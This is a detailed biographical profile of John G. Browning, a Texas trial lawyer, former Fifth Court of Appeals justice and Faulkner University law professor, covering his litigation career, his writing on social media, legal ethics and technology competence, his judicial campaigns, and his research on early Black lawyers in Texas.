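# John G. Browning: Texas trial lawyer, appellate justice and writer on legal technology and ethics

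## Legal education, litigation practice and State Bar work

John G. Browning is a Texas civil litigator, former appellate justice and law professor who writes about how new technology affects lawyers' and judges' work and ethical duties. Lawyers know him mainly for his books and articles on social media and the law, beginning with a 2010 book for the legal publisher West, and for his law review articles on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. He also chaired the State Bar of Texas's first taskforce on artificial intelligence. According to *John G. Browning*, a biography from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas dating from about 2020, nearly 350 law review articles had cited his work by then, as had practice guides in 11 states and courts in Texas, California, New York and elsewhere. Such figures probably come from Browning himself.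 The Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' association that has hosted him as a speaker, notes on its page about him that speakers usually supply their own biographies.

### Rutgers, the University of Texas and Bryan Garner

Browning earned bachelor's degrees in history and comparative literature from Rutgers University in 1986 and a law degree from the University of Texas in 1989. He has held a Texas law license since 1989 and later added one in Oklahoma. He has no technical training, and in a 2020 interview on the Texas Appellate Law Podcast he described himself as a historian by training and recalled winning an undergraduate prize for a paper on all-Black units in the Revolutionary War.

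Browning did not make the law review at Texas, the student-edited journal where ambitious law students usually learn to write for publication. In his final year he answered an advertisement from Bryan Garner, then a young law teacher who had published one book, and became Garner's first research assistant. Garner went on to edit *Black's Law Dictionary* and became the best-known American authority on legal prose. Browning remembers poring over a Scottish law dictionary from the 1400s and compares the job to cleaning Michelangelo's paintbrushes.

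The story comes from Browning himself, though the dates fit, since Garner's first book, *A Dictionary of Modern Legal Usage*, came out in 1987. Browning calls Garner a mentor and says the two have stayed friends. Browning later became president of Scribes, the American Society of Legal Writers, according to *John Browning*, his faculty page at Faulkner University in Alabama, where he now teaches.

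### Insurance defense and the small firm

His first job was at a mid-sized insurance defense firm in Dallas. When someone sues a driver or business with liability insurance, the insurer normally picks and pays the defense lawyer, although the lawyer's client is the policyholder. There tends to be a lot of this work, and much of it is routine, so a young lawyer can get into court early. Browning says he tried his first case within a couple of months of getting his license and made partner in five years. In the Butler Snow interview, he made partner at that first firm, but according to the written biography beneath the transcript, it was at his "next firm."

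After a few years as a partner, Browning opened a small firm and ran it for about ten years. There he took on much more commercial, employment and intellectual property litigation, and he gives tort reform as one reason. Tort reform refers to a series of Texas laws, chiefly from 1995 and 2003, that capped some kinds of damages and made certain injury suits harder to bring. Browning says only that it affected the Texas courts, but laws that discourage plaintiffs from suing also reduce the work for defense lawyers. In the intellectual property cases, his law partner, who specialized in the field and had a physics doctorate from Princeton, supplied the technical knowledge and Browning the courtroom experience.

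Browning also handled appeals from the start, with his first reported appellate decision in 1990. Large firms often have a separate appellate group, but most small and mid-sized ones do not. If he won a summary judgment (a ruling that decides a case before trial because no important fact is in dispute) and the other side appealed, he defended the ruling himself. He also handled the appeal himself when he thought a judge or jury had got a case wrong. He argues that the lawyer who framed the issues in the trial court knows them best. Other lawyers later brought him into appeals from cases he had not tried. By 2020, by his own count, he had argued before justices of 11 of the 14 intermediate appellate courts Texas then had.

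In an article for a British barristers' magazine, excerpted on Counsel's *John G Browning* page, Browning said he had made his living for twenty-five years as a trial lawyer defending individuals and businesses, and that trials were becoming scarcer. It would therefore be misleading to describe him as mainly an appellate specialist.

### The file-sharing cases

In the best-documented case from the small firm, Browning defended David Greubel, a father of four from Arlington, Texas, against five large record companies, including Arista Records. The companies sued Greubel in federal court in Fort Worth on August 19, 2005, alleging that he had used an online file-sharing network to copy and distribute their recordings. According to Pfund's (2006) profile of Browning in *Texas Super Lawyers* magazine, *Download This Story*, Greubel faced a settlement of up to $9,000. Then his teenage daughter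 wrote to a rapper whose song about downloading she liked. The rapper's management company, Nettwerk, which also managed one of the singers whose music was at issue, agreed to pay for the defense and any penalty.

In such suits, Browning told Pfund, the recording industry first sued 100 to 150 unnamed defendants at once, knowing only the internet address each had used. It could then ask the court for permission to subpoena the internet providers. Courts routinely agreed, and the providers handed over the account holders' names. This method could identify the wrong person, because the account holder had not necessarily downloaded anything. Browning estimated that more than half of his clients in these cases were parents whose names were on the household account. One client was a Fort Hood soldier who owned no computer and was overseas at the time of the alleged downloading, but whose roommates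 had computers. Browning had earlier defended people whom DirecTV accused of pirating satellite television, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called on him again when the music suits began. He took many of these cases at reduced fees, which he could afford because he also had corporate clients as large as Wal-Mart.

In February 2006 Greubel's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the complaint was a form document with too little detail, that the copyright owner's exclusive right to distribute covers physical copies and not electronic transmissions, and that listing songs where others could find them is not distribution. According to *Motion to Dismiss Made in Texas in Arista v. Greubel* (2006), a post on Recording Industry vs. The People, a blog that followed these suits, they also argued that seeking $750 a song was unconstitutional when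 the actual loss was 99 cents. In the comments, Ray Beckerman, the lawyer who ran the blog, wrote that the industry had used the same boilerplate in about 19,000 cases and predicted that a correct ruling would end this one.

On September 1, 2006, Judge Means denied the motion in *Arista Records LLC v. Greubel* (Means, 2006). The defense had wanted the companies to identify each work, their ownership of it, its registration, and the acts and dates of infringement. Means held that copyright suits need only meet the ordinary federal standard, a short and plain statement that gives the defendant fair notice. He found that a partial song list and a printout of 1,087 files, allegedly from Greubel's computer, met that standard, and that the details could wait for discovery, when the parties exchange evidence.

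Means found that courts had not hesitated to treat electronic distribution through file-sharing as infringement. Whether merely making files available counted as distribution was a harder question. He accepted that distribution generally requires someone to pass on a copy, but he cited a 1997 appeals court decision that a church library had distributed unauthorized copies by putting them on its shelves and in its catalog, even without any record of a loan. Making files available might therefore count in some circumstances, and Means wanted the facts developed before the question was decided. His ruling left open whether Greubel had infringed anything.

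The report of the decision by Means lists Browning, in Dallas, and two lawyers from a Chicago firm for the defense, so the loss was not Browning's alone. The result was not unusual, since other federal courts had already refused to dismiss nearly identical complaints. Browning's objection to the lack of investigation before the suits is reasonable, but it concerns whether a particular defendant did the downloading. A judge cannot settle that question on a motion to dismiss, because at that stage the judge has to take the plaintiff's factual allegations as true.

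### National and Texas firms

Browning left the small firm for the Dallas office of a national one, and changed firms several times over the next decade or so. Insurance Journal (2009) reported his move from Gordon & Rees to Thompson Coe, a Texas-based firm that specializes in legal services for the insurance industry. Two associates, including Ryan Cole, moved with him. By October 2012 he was the founding partner of the Dallas office of Lewis Brisbois Bisgaard & Smith, according to Risk Management's *John G. Browning* page. CLM's *John Browning*, a speaker's page from an association for claims and litigation managers, lists him as the office's managing partner.

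He told the podcast hosts that he tired of national firms, partly because people on the coasts did not always understand how Texans do things. One of Dallas's oldest firms then recruited him, and he stayed about four years. He did not name the firm, but it was almost certainly Passman & Jones. Law360's *John G. Browning (Dallas, TX)* lists him there on two federal injury cases from August 2016, and he was a shareholder there when he and Slaughter presented *The Ethics of Social Media Use* (Browning and Slaughter, 2017) at a conference in Austin. In September 2019 he joined the Plano office of Spencer Fane, a firm based in Kansas City, according to *John Browning Sworn in to Court of Appeals in Dallas* (Posgate, 2020). He left within a year, when the governor appointed him to the Fifth Court of Appeals.

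Descriptions of his work hardly changed through these moves. They listed employment, intellectual property and commercial cases, and the defense of product liability, professional liability and negligence claims. He found the subject of his first book in insurance defense work. Insurers had long paid investigators to watch claimants they suspected of exaggerating, and Browning noticed that people had begun to post the same kind of evidence about themselves.

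### The regulation of Texas lawyers

Texas lawyers answer to the Supreme Court of Texas, which licenses them and oversees the State Bar, a public body that every lawyer practicing in the state must join. Their binding ethics code, the Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct, largely tracks the American Bar Association's Model Rules, with local differences. Four of its duties matter most for Browning's later writing:

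- Competence: a lawyer must have, or acquire, the knowledge and skill that a client's matter needs.
- Confidentiality: a lawyer must not reveal or misuse information about a client unless the client consents or the rules make an exception.
- Supervision: a lawyer in charge of other lawyers or of staff must take reasonable steps to see that their work complies with the rules.
- Candor: a lawyer must not mislead a court about facts or law, and must disclose binding authority that goes directly against the client if the other side has not.

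In the Butler Snow interview, Browning gave an example of the last duty. A lawyer with a case before his court wrote to the justices before oral argument that a new decision had gutted the lawyer's central argument. Browning said the letter raised the lawyer's credibility with the whole panel.

Browning served two terms on a State Bar grievance committee, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Browning To Fifth Court of Appeals* (2020). These committees are local panels of volunteers, two-thirds of them lawyers and one-third members of the public. Disciplinary staff screen each complaint first. A panel can then dismiss a weak complaint. For a stronger one, it can hear evidence and impose a sanction, up to disbarment, unless the accused lawyer chooses to go before a trial court.

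The Supreme Court of Texas also appointed him to the Professional Ethics Committee, which answers lawyers' questions about how the rules apply to a situation but does not discipline anyone. Its published opinions guide the profession without binding the Supreme Court. Legal Ethics Texas' *John Browning* credits him with writing some of them, but the committee issues opinions under its own name, so readers cannot tell which are his. According to the same biography, he has also defended lawyers in malpractice suits and disciplinary proceedings. He had therefore judged complaints, interpreted the rules and represented accused lawyers, which is better preparation for writing about legal ethics than most trial lawyers get.

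His other State Bar posts carried influence but no disciplinary power. While at Spencer Fane, he chaired the Computer and Technology Section, a voluntary group for lawyers interested in the subject. He was its immediate past chair by August 2020, so his term probably ended that summer. He had also chaired the board of the *Texas Bar Journal*, the Bar's magazine. According to Scholastica's *Social Media in the Law Interview with John Browning*, he had chaired the Dallas Bar Association's legal ethics committee as well.

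Browning returned to history through his magazine post. While preparing an issue on pioneers in the profession, he realized that nobody had reliably established who the first African-American lawyer in Texas was. He and Carolyn Wright, a former chief justice of the Dallas court of appeals, identified William A. Price, who joined the bar in about 1873 and was elected Fort Bend County attorney in 1876. The research led him into campaigns for courts to grant posthumous bar admission to people they had turned away because of race.

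### How long he practiced, and where he practices now

The Federalist Society says Browning practiced for thirty-one years before August 2020, which fits his licensing in 1989. Faulkner University says he practiced civil litigation for thirty-five years before joining its faculty in 2021. That cannot be right, because he had been licensed for only about thirty-two years by then, including four months as a justice. The larger figure probably counts up to the time of writing, since Faulkner's list of his publications runs into 2024, thirty-five years after he was licensed.

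It is also unclear when he left Spencer Fane. He gave up his partnership to become a justice, and his term ended on December 31, 2020, according to Ballotpedia's *John Browning*. Yet the State Bar of Texas' *Hon. John G. Browning Bio*, from October 2023, describes him as a partner at the firm. The same sentence calls him a former justice, and the next gives his post at Faulkner, so someone had updated the text since 2021. He probably returned to the firm after leaving the court and practiced while teaching, but no announcement confirms this, and the description of him as a partner could be left over from an older version.

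Browning still practices and teaches. Legal Ethics Texas lists him as of counsel at Ryan G. Cole Law in McKinney, north of Dallas, and as a professor at Faulkner. "Of counsel" usually describes a lawyer with a continuing tie to a firm who is neither a partner nor an associate. Best Lawyers, which has recognized him since 2026 for arbitration and commercial litigation, lists the same firm in *John G. Browning*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners that elected him a member, lists only the Faulkner post. The McKinney firm's name suggests that its founder is the Ryan Cole who moved to Thompson Coe with Browning in 2009 as his junior.

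## Books and articles on social media and the law

Browning dates his interest in social media to 2003 or 2004, when MySpace and then Facebook appeared. He was defending injury claims at the time, and claimants had begun to post the kind of information that insurers used to pay investigators to find. His early material probably came mostly from MySpace, because Facebook at first admitted only students. He told Scholastica that many of the first court decisions he wrote about concerned MySpace. He used people's posts to contradict what they said in court. Other lawyers noticed the results, and bar associations asked him to speak and then write on the subject.

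West then approached Browning. He later told Butler Snow that the publisher wanted a book on social media, which it still regarded as a passing phenomenon. He offered to write a chapter or two, and West asked him to write the whole book.

### Three books, or five

Browning wrote *The Lawyer's Guide to Social Networking* (2010) for lawyers in almost any field. The 227-page book, from West's Aspatore imprint, has a foreword by Wallace Jefferson, then chief justice of the Supreme Court of Texas. According to the publisher's description, it covers the use of social media posts in criminal, family, injury, employment and commercial cases, including when the other side must hand them over and when a court will admit them as evidence. It also covers serving court papers through a social network, online activity by judges and jurors, and marketing a law practice.

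Browning calls it the first book on the subject. His own statement is the only evidence for this, since the publisher promoted it only as a comprehensive book. He also says that law schools around the country use it as a text. SMU, in Dallas, certainly used it, in a course Browning taught himself. He had not written the book for students, so he gave them a packet of cases and statutes to go with it.

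West wanted the second book, a social media litigation guide published in 2014, to be a practical desk reference for lawyers. Both West books had a chapter on ethics. The American Bar Association then asked Browning and Jan Jacobowitz, who taught at the University of Miami's law school, for an entire book on the subject. In *Legal Ethics and Social Media* (2017), Jacobowitz and Browning start from the position that every existing ethics rule still applies to tweets, status updates and videos. The second edition, Jacobowitz and Browning (2022), has 318 pages. It begins with digital competence, then covers researching a case online, advising clients about their posts, and discovery. The publisher's list of topics also includes lawyers' advertising and judges.

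Biographies from Faulkner University and Legal Ethics Texas credit Browning with five law books. Faulkner's list reaches five if the second edition of one book is counted separately. It includes three titles he wrote and *Texas Business & Commerce Code Plus*, an annotated statute book he has edited since 2021.

Browning may count his books differently, however. The author's note to his *Should Judges Have a Duty of Tech Competence?* (2020) already credits him with four, before the edited code and the second edition came out. The fourth could be *Cases and Materials on Social Media and the Law*, a casebook he told Scholastica would soon be out from Carolina Academic Press. A Dallas Bar Association biography from 2017 or later still lists it as forthcoming, and Faulkner's list leaves it out, so it probably never appeared.

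### A back injury and some holiday photographs

Most of Browning's articles concern problems that come up in ordinary lawsuits. Suppose a delivery driver slips on a wet floor and sues the store, saying he hurt his back and can no longer lift anything heavy. A month later he posts photographs from a beach holiday, including one of him carrying his nephew on his shoulders.

If the photographs are public, the store's lawyer can look at them. Browning (2014) reports in *Going Social* that courts nationwide see nothing wrong with this. If the driver has restricted them to friends, the lawyer has to ask for them in discovery, a process Browning had written about in *Digging for the Digital Dirt* (2011). Some courts at first allowed lawyers very broad requests, and a few even ordered people to hand over their Facebook passwords. By 2014 the trend was to refuse requests that were too broad or sought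 irrelevant material. Browning therefore advises lawyers to tie each request to a particular claim or defense and to a period of time. The store's lawyer would do better to ask for photographs of the driver's physical activities since he fell than for his whole account.

The store might also have good reason to ask for older photographs. In *A Clean Slate or a Trip to the Disciplinary Board?* (Creighton Law Review, 2015), Browning quotes a Florida appeals court on their value. Jurors who award damages for a lost quality of life have to compare the plaintiff's life before and after the accident. The court thought photographs posted before the accident were especially good evidence because the plaintiff had no motive to manipulate them then. Later photographs can still contradict the claim, but a single picture of a man with a child on his shoulders does not show whether his back hurt the next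 morning.

The lawyer may not send the driver a friend request to get around the privacy settings. A lawyer must not communicate about a case with someone who is represented in it unless that person's lawyer agrees, and a paralegal cannot do it on the lawyer's behalf. According to Browning, two New Jersey lawyers got into trouble this way. A lawyer also may not use a false identity to approach a witness. In Ohio, a defense lawyer's investigator allegedly did this to a girl who was suing over an injury, which led to a second suit, for invasion of privacy, against the lawyer, the investigator and the insurance company. An assistant prosecutor in the same state posed on Facebook as the mother of a murder defendant's child, hoping to talk two alibi witnesses out of testifying. He caused a mistrial and lost his job.

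Police have more freedom than private lawyers to gain access to restricted posts. In *A Clean Slate*, Browning describes two federal criminal cases. In the first, a suspect's Facebook friend cooperated with the government and let investigators see the suspect's restricted posts. In the second, officers set up a bogus Instagram account and the suspect accepted their request. The judges found no breach of the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. But that amendment limits the government, and these rulings do not release private lawyers from the ethics rules, so the store's lawyer could not use a bogus account as the officers did.

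In an article for *Family Lawyer Magazine* from about 2014, Browning warns lawyers about telling clients to take down damaging photographs. His example is a wrongful death suit in Virginia. The widower's Facebook page had photographs of him drinking, surrounded by women, in a T-shirt declaring his love of "hot moms." His lawyer told a paralegal to have him clean up the page. The widower deleted the photographs and deactivated the account, and the lawyer then had him swear that he had no Facebook account. The judge told the jury that it could hold the missing evidence against the widower. The court sanctioned the lawyer $542,000 and the client $180,000, and the lawyer lost his license for five years. Because the case involved a false sworn answer as well as deletion, it is a poor guide to the penalties for deletion alone.

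Bar ethics committees have given more useful guidance, and Browning compares several of their opinions. They agree that a lawyer may advise a client to use stricter privacy settings, but they differ on removing posts. The New York County Lawyers Association concluded in 2013 that a client may take posts down if this does not break the law on destroying evidence. Browning found this troubling and complained that the committee gave no explanation. The passage he quotes does explain that the content generally survives online or on the user's computer, but this is a weak reason because people do delete their only copy. Philadelphia's committee was stricter, and held that a lawyer may not let a client destroy relevant material and must take steps to preserve it. The Pennsylvania Bar Association adopted this approach and accepted removal from the page as long as the lawyer keeps the material. A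 Florida committee considered forbidding removal even with a saved copy.

Browning advises lawyers to preserve evidence first. The driver's lawyer can tell him to make his account private and to think before he posts again. The lawyer should save the holiday photographs before anything comes down, and must produce them if the store properly asks for them. Browning had already written about lost and destroyed evidence in *Burn after Reading* (2013), and in the magazine article he calls the question of removing posts still somewhat murky. Even changing privacy settings carries some risk. In a Texas bankruptcy case he cites, a man made his Facebook account private after the incident that led to an injury suit. The judge treated this as support for finding that he had meant to cause the injury, a finding that kept bankruptcy from clearing the debt.

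### Jurors and judges

Browning told Scholastica that he looks up prospective jurors online as soon as jury selection begins. The American Bar Association and several state ethics committees allow this if the lawyer does not communicate with the juror. Sites such as LinkedIn complicate that condition because they can notify people that someone has viewed their profile. Browning says many lawyers regard failing to do the research as close to malpractice, but most of the authorities he cites only permit it. In 2014 he could name one state, Missouri, where lawyers had a duty to do it.

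Jurors also go online to look up the parties or talk about the trial. Browning told Scholastica of an epidemic of mistrials and overturned convictions as a result, but gave no figures. Texas and the federal courts have changed their instructions to warn jurors against doing this. Browning's 2020 article describes a man in the jury pool for Harvey Weinstein's New York trial who narrowly avoided jail after tweeting about using his jury service to promote a novel.

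Browning and Don Willett, then a justice of the Supreme Court of Texas, wrote an article in favor of judges joining social media, provided they follow certain rules, according to *Judges Stink At Social Media, And It's Impacting Cases* (Today's General Counsel, 2016). One of their examples was Edward Bearse, a Minnesota judge who posted about a sex-trafficking trial while presiding over it. The defendant was found guilty but won a new trial. Bearse said he was new to Facebook and had not realized the public could read his posts.

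Most writing on judges and social media had dealt with their posts or online friendships. Browning (2022), in *Judged by the (Digital) Company You Keep*, considered smaller acts, such as following an account or liking, sharing or retweeting other people's posts. He argues that these can also create an appearance of impropriety and weaken public confidence in judges. His argument depends on judges' ethical duty to avoid looking biased as well as being biased. A judge who likes a post may mean very little by it, but a litigant who sees it cannot know that. The article won the Texas Bar Foundation's 2023 prize for an outstanding law review article. According to the State Bar of Texas, the prize is open to articles on law and the legal profession published in a Texas law review in the previous year, so the field is fairly small.

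Two cases that Browning described in 2020 show how far courts accept this reasoning. In Wisconsin, Judge Michael Bitney accepted a Facebook friend request from a mother while he was deciding her custody dispute, in which she accused the father of domestic abuse. She liked 18 of his posts, and liked and shared other people's posts, including one about domestic violence. Bitney did not respond to her activity, but he ruled for her without disclosing the connection. The state's court of appeals threw out his ruling because of the great risk of actual bias.

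In California, Judge William Shubb followed the Twitter account of the federal prosecutors in a wildfire case. After ruling in their favor, he allegedly tweeted a news headline about the ruling with a link. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let his ruling stand. It reasoned that many people follow official accounts for news, and that following one is no evidence of a personal relationship. It also held that a bare headline and link did not show bias plainly enough to require him to step aside retroactively. Browning thought the court had missed a chance to teach judges a lesson. The decision is compatible with the one in Bitney's case, though, because Bitney had accepted a private litigant as a friend in the middle of her case. Together, the decisions suggest that a like or a follow matters mainly when it reveals a connection to someone in the case.

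### The duty of technological competence

Browning blames many of these mistakes on ignorance of how the technology works. Lawyers have had some form of duty to understand it since August 2012, when the American Bar Association amended the official comment on its competence rule. Lawyers were already expected to keep up with changes in the law and its practice, and the amendment added "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology." Comments explain the rules and do not create separate obligations, so the Association presented this as part of the competence that lawyers already owed. Each state then decided whether to adopt the change. The Texas Supreme Court did so by order in February 2019, and Browning (2022), in *The Duty of Technology Competence*, counted 40 states that had adopted it by April 2022. Alabama was not among them, and in 2023 he published an article urging the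 state to adopt it.

He has taken this message to many audiences, sometimes with little rewriting. A passage on digital competence in his 2018 course paper for the American College of Bankruptcy reappears almost word for word in The Federal Lawyer (2019). To show that courts also expect more of lawyers, he cites a 2013 Ninth Circuit decision in favor of a criminal defendant. The court found the defendant's representation constitutionally inadequate because his lawyer had failed to look into an online statement in which the alleged victim of sexual abuse took back the accusation. The decision concerned the right to effective counsel rather than the ethics rules, but it shows that failing to look online can decide a case.

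In 2020 Browning argued that judges should have a similar duty, which neither the Association's model code for judges nor any state's code then included. The legal technology writer Robert Ambrogi had already proposed one in a 2019 column for Above the Law. Browning's reasons include the growing amount of digital evidence and attacks on court computers, such as one that left the staff of a Texas county's courts working with pencil and paper. He also cites a 2019 survey of federal judges in which only 30% were satisfied with their own technology training. A company that sells technology to lawyers helped run the survey, so it had an interest in the result.

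The main objection to a separate duty to understand technology is that the model code already requires judges to be competent, and the comment on that rule requires the skill "reasonably necessary" for the job. Marla Greenstein, who directed Alaska's judicial conduct commission, read the comment as already covering some knowledge of technology. On that reading, a separate duty would add little except uncertainty, because nobody can say in advance which technology is relevant or how well a judge has to understand it. Browning accepts that the existing comment could cover such knowledge.

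He replies more directly to a related objection, that judges can rely on the lawyers before them to explain technology, as they do with any other unfamiliar subject. He wants judges to meet a basic standard like the one most states already set for lawyers. He does not ask them to follow William Alsup, a federal judge who taught himself to program in Java for a dispute between Oracle and Google. He argues that judges need basic competence to run their courts as well as to decide cases. This is a fair answer for email and computer security, where a judge has no opposing lawyers to turn to.

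The survey supports better training more clearly than it supports a new rule. Browning's most extreme example is Bruce Scolton, a New York town judge who did not use his court email for more than three years. Scolton resigned after the state's conduct commission charged him under existing rules. Minnesota's judicial board likewise reprimanded Bearse without a technology rule. In another example, a lawyer claimed a family emergency in Mexico City, and opposing counsel found Instagram pictures of her by a pool in Miami. Canada has gone further than the United States. In 2021 its judicial council called for proficiency in technology in its ethics principles for judges, LawNext reported.

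### Citations by courts

According to Browning's biographies, courts outside Texas, California and New York have also cited his work. A 2017 biography from UT Law CLE, the University of Texas's continuing education program for lawyers, lists Maryland, Tennessee and Florida, and the biographical note to his 2020 article adds Puerto Rico. Neither names a case, so it is unclear whether any judge relied on his reasoning or only cited an article in a footnote. His influence on other legal writers is clearer. For example, an article in The Florida Bar's journal draws on his views about judges and social media.

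## The Dallas court of appeals and the move to law teaching

Browning had been writing about judges for years when he ran for the Fifth Court of Appeals in 2018. The court, based in Dallas, hears civil and criminal appeals from the trial courts of six counties. Above it are the state's two highest courts, one for civil cases and one for criminal. The justices read the trial record and the lawyers' written arguments and, without retrying the case, decide whether the trial court made a legal mistake serious enough to affect the result. Three justices normally decide each appeal, but all thirteen can sit together on an important one.

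Texas elects its court of appeals justices to six-year terms. Candidates run under a party label and must first win their party's primary. If a seat becomes vacant mid-term, the governor appoints someone to hold it until the next general election.

### The 2018 and 2020 elections

Browning ran as a Republican for Place 11, one of the court's thirteen numbered seats. According to Ballotpedia, he won the March 2018 primary with 57.1% of the vote against Tom Nowak and Dan Wyde. At the time, Republicans held every seat on the court, and he told Butler Snow that people regarded the primary as the hard part. In November he lost to Cory Carlyle, a Democrat, by 47.3% to 52.7%. Republicans lost all eight seats up for election that year. By Browning's account, six of the defeated candidates were sitting justices.

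He blamed enthusiasm for Beto O'Rourke, the Democrat then running for the U.S. Senate, and straight-ticket voting, which let Texans vote for all of a party's candidates with a single mark. He had stayed in private practice during the campaign and continued there afterward.

Justice David Bridges, the court's longest-serving member, died in a car crash on July 25, 2020. He had already won the Republican primary for another term in Place 6, so the party needed a new candidate for November. Within days, local party leaders approached Browning, whom Bridges had encouraged to run in 2018. Browning says he agreed only after Bridges's widow told him, the night before the funeral, that her husband would have wanted him to take the seat.

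On August 15, Republican precinct and county chairs from the six counties chose Browning over a Dallas judge. Governor Greg Abbott appointed him to the vacant seat on August 24 for a term ending December 31. Carolyn Wright, the court's retired chief justice, swore him in on August 31, as Posgate reported. Browning called the short campaign "hardly ideal" but said it was always better to run as the incumbent. Craig Smith, a Democratic district judge from Dallas County, beat him on November 3.

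Smith won by 52.7% to 47.3%, the same margin as in Browning's first defeat. Texas had abolished straight-ticket voting in the meantime, which weakens Browning's explanation for the 2018 result. Few voters know much about candidates for an intermediate court, so in both years most probably voted by party rather than on their opinion of Browning.

When Abbott appointed him, Browning was already municipal judge for the city of Lavon, northeast of Dallas, according to the Office of the Texas Governor. Municipal courts in Texas deal mainly with traffic tickets, breaches of city ordinances and other minor offenses that carry only a fine, so the post did little to prepare him for appellate work, and his thirty years of handling appeals were more useful.

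### Four months as a justice

Browning said in his October 2020 interview with Butler Snow that he issued his first opinion within a week of starting the job. For his first month he was also one of three justices who handled emergency filings on top of their regular cases. These included petitions for mandamus, in which a party asks the appeals court to order a trial judge to correct a ruling before the case ends. A lawyer with a trial set for Monday might ask for an emergency stay on Friday night, and Browning would spend his Saturday on it.

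The court was hearing arguments by Zoom because of the pandemic. In one case the full court sat with a visiting justice who had been on the original panel, making fourteen judges in all. The chief justice barred questions for the first few minutes of each side's argument so that the lawyers could set out their main points. Carlyle was now one of Browning's colleagues, and both their names appear on the letterhead of an October 5 letter from the Texas Fifth Court of Appeals (2020).

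The amount of preparation the work took surprised Browning. He had thought he prepared hard as an advocate, but he had been preparing only one side, and a justice has to understand both sides' arguments fully before hearing them. He said he had gained new respect for the court's staff attorneys, who help with this. At the same time, he was campaigning across six counties in the evenings and at weekends, and still had articles due. He finished one for a law review at about two in the morning, a couple of hours after its deadline.

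His advice to lawyers was mostly about keeping the court's trust. He urged them to be candid about unfavorable decisions, and not to misrepresent the record or the authorities, because the justices read both. He had noticed more sarcasm and personal attacks in briefs since the pandemic began, which did not impress the justices.

Browning's own decisions are hard to trace. Justia's *Texas Court of Appeals, Fifth District Decisions 2020* has 1,507 entries. Most are memorandum opinions, the form Texas appeals courts use when the law is already settled, and most entries don't name the author. If the thirteen justices had shared the entries equally, each would have had fewer than 40 over four months, and even fewer cases, because many cases are listed more than once. Browning also voted on cases in which a colleague wrote the opinion. His biographies don't name any cases from his time on the court.

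Browning served on the court for four months, which left too small a record to identify a judicial philosophy or to compare him with justices who served for years. But his time there gave him inside knowledge of an appeals court, which is useful to someone who writes about judges.

### Faulkner University

Browning joined the law faculty of Faulkner University, a private Christian university in Montgomery, Alabama, in 2021. Most of the courses Faulkner lists for him match his earlier work: torts (the law of injuries and other civil wrongs), professional responsibility, intellectual property, and an advanced writing seminar on law and emerging technologies. The list also includes federal courts and law office management.

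He had taught part-time for years before that. By 2020 he had spent nine years as an adjunct professor at SMU, and he has held adjunct posts at Texas A&M and Texas Tech. He has also taught judges, including for the Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, and the Texas Center for the Judiciary.

His biographies give different academic ranks. A page from Faulkner University's old website calls him an associate professor of law and chair of the State Bar's AI taskforce, a post he left in June 2024. Legal Talk Network's *John G. Browning*, a biography written after he stepped down, calls him a professor of law. The American Law Institute also calls him "Professor," but only as a form of address. Faulkner probably promoted him around 2024, but he may well have supplied the later biography himself, and Faulkner Law's *Employee Directory* gives no professorial rank. The safest description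 is "Distinguished Jurist in Residence," a title usually given to former judges, because the directory, the older page and the later biography all use it.

According to Legal Talk Network, he was also president of Scribes and chair of the Institute for Law and Technology. The institute is part of the Center for American and International Law, a nonprofit near Dallas that runs courses for lawyers. Both posts suit him, because most of his influence has come through writing and continuing education.

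Browning has won many awards, many of them from Texas lawyers' organizations. For service to the profession, he received a certificate of merit from the State Bar's presidents and the Texas Bar College's professionalism award, both in 2016, and a presidential citation from the Dallas Bar Association in 2020. The State Bar's litigation section gave him a lifetime achievement award in 2022. He has also received two national honors. The American Bar Association gave him a Silver Gavel Award in 2022, and the National Judicial College named him a "Courageous Judge" in 2023. Faulkner University does not explain what either was for, but the "Courageous Judge" honor may have more to do with his historical campaigns than with any ruling in his four months as a justice.

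### The first Black lawyers in Texas

While searching for the state's first Black lawyer, William A. Price, Browning and Wright corrected several other mistakes. Newspapers had credited Craig Watkins, who became Dallas County's district attorney in 2007, as the first African American in Texas to hold such a post, but Price had been Fort Bend County's attorney about 130 years earlier. The county's list of past officials left him out, but Browning found his oath of office and letter of resignation in the election records. Price had also been a justice of the peace, which in Browning's view made him the state's first Black judge.

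Price later moved to Kansas and won a case in that state's supreme court. Browning told Butler Snow that the ruling "essentially laid the foundation" for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 U.S. Supreme Court decision against school segregation. That is probably too strong. *Brown* combined suits from several states, including Kansas, and the Court decided it under the federal Constitution, so a much earlier state ruling can have been only one step toward it.

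Another of his subjects is John N. Johnson, who sued railroads over separate and unequal cars for Black passengers. Panels of white lawyers in Brazos County turned Johnson down twice, in 1881 and 1882, before he got his license. In 1883 he became the first African American admitted to practice before the Supreme Court of Texas. Browning and Wright published their research in the *Texas Bar Journal* in 2014 and later, at greater length, in the Howard University law journal.

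Browning also became editor-in-chief of the Texas Supreme Court Historical Society's journal. For the Winter 2021 issue (Texas Supreme Court Historical Society, 2021), he wrote the editor's column, an article on an 1897 case about whether Ricardo Rodriguez, a Mexican immigrant, could become a U.S. citizen, an account of a posthumous bar admission, and, with Josiah Daniel, a piece on the state's defunct law schools. The society gave him its President's Award in 2022. Because he was a trustee of the society and edited its journal, the award is better evidence of the work he put in than of how outsiders judged his scholarship.

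### J.H. Williams

J.H. Williams, whose admission Browning described in that issue, was a Black merchant in his late twenties who had been studying law on his own. In December 1882 he traveled about eighty miles from Mineola to Dallas to apply for a license. At the time a district judge could admit an applicant after a few local lawyers had examined him. Williams's four examiners split evenly on whether he was qualified. The next day the judge, a former Confederate officer named George Aldredge, appointed three different lawyers, who recommended against him. Aldredge turned him down, and there is no record of what Williams did afterward.

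The story survives only in newspaper reports. In *Posthumous bar admission granted in case of Black man*, Browning told the ABA Journal that the papers covered the application because a Black applicant was such a novelty. The reports do not give race as the reason for the refusal, but Browning infers it in *Righting Past Wrongs* (2021) from how easy the examination usually was. A historian of the Dallas bar found only two applicants who failed before 1890, and Williams was one of them. Half of his first committee had also been willing to pass him.

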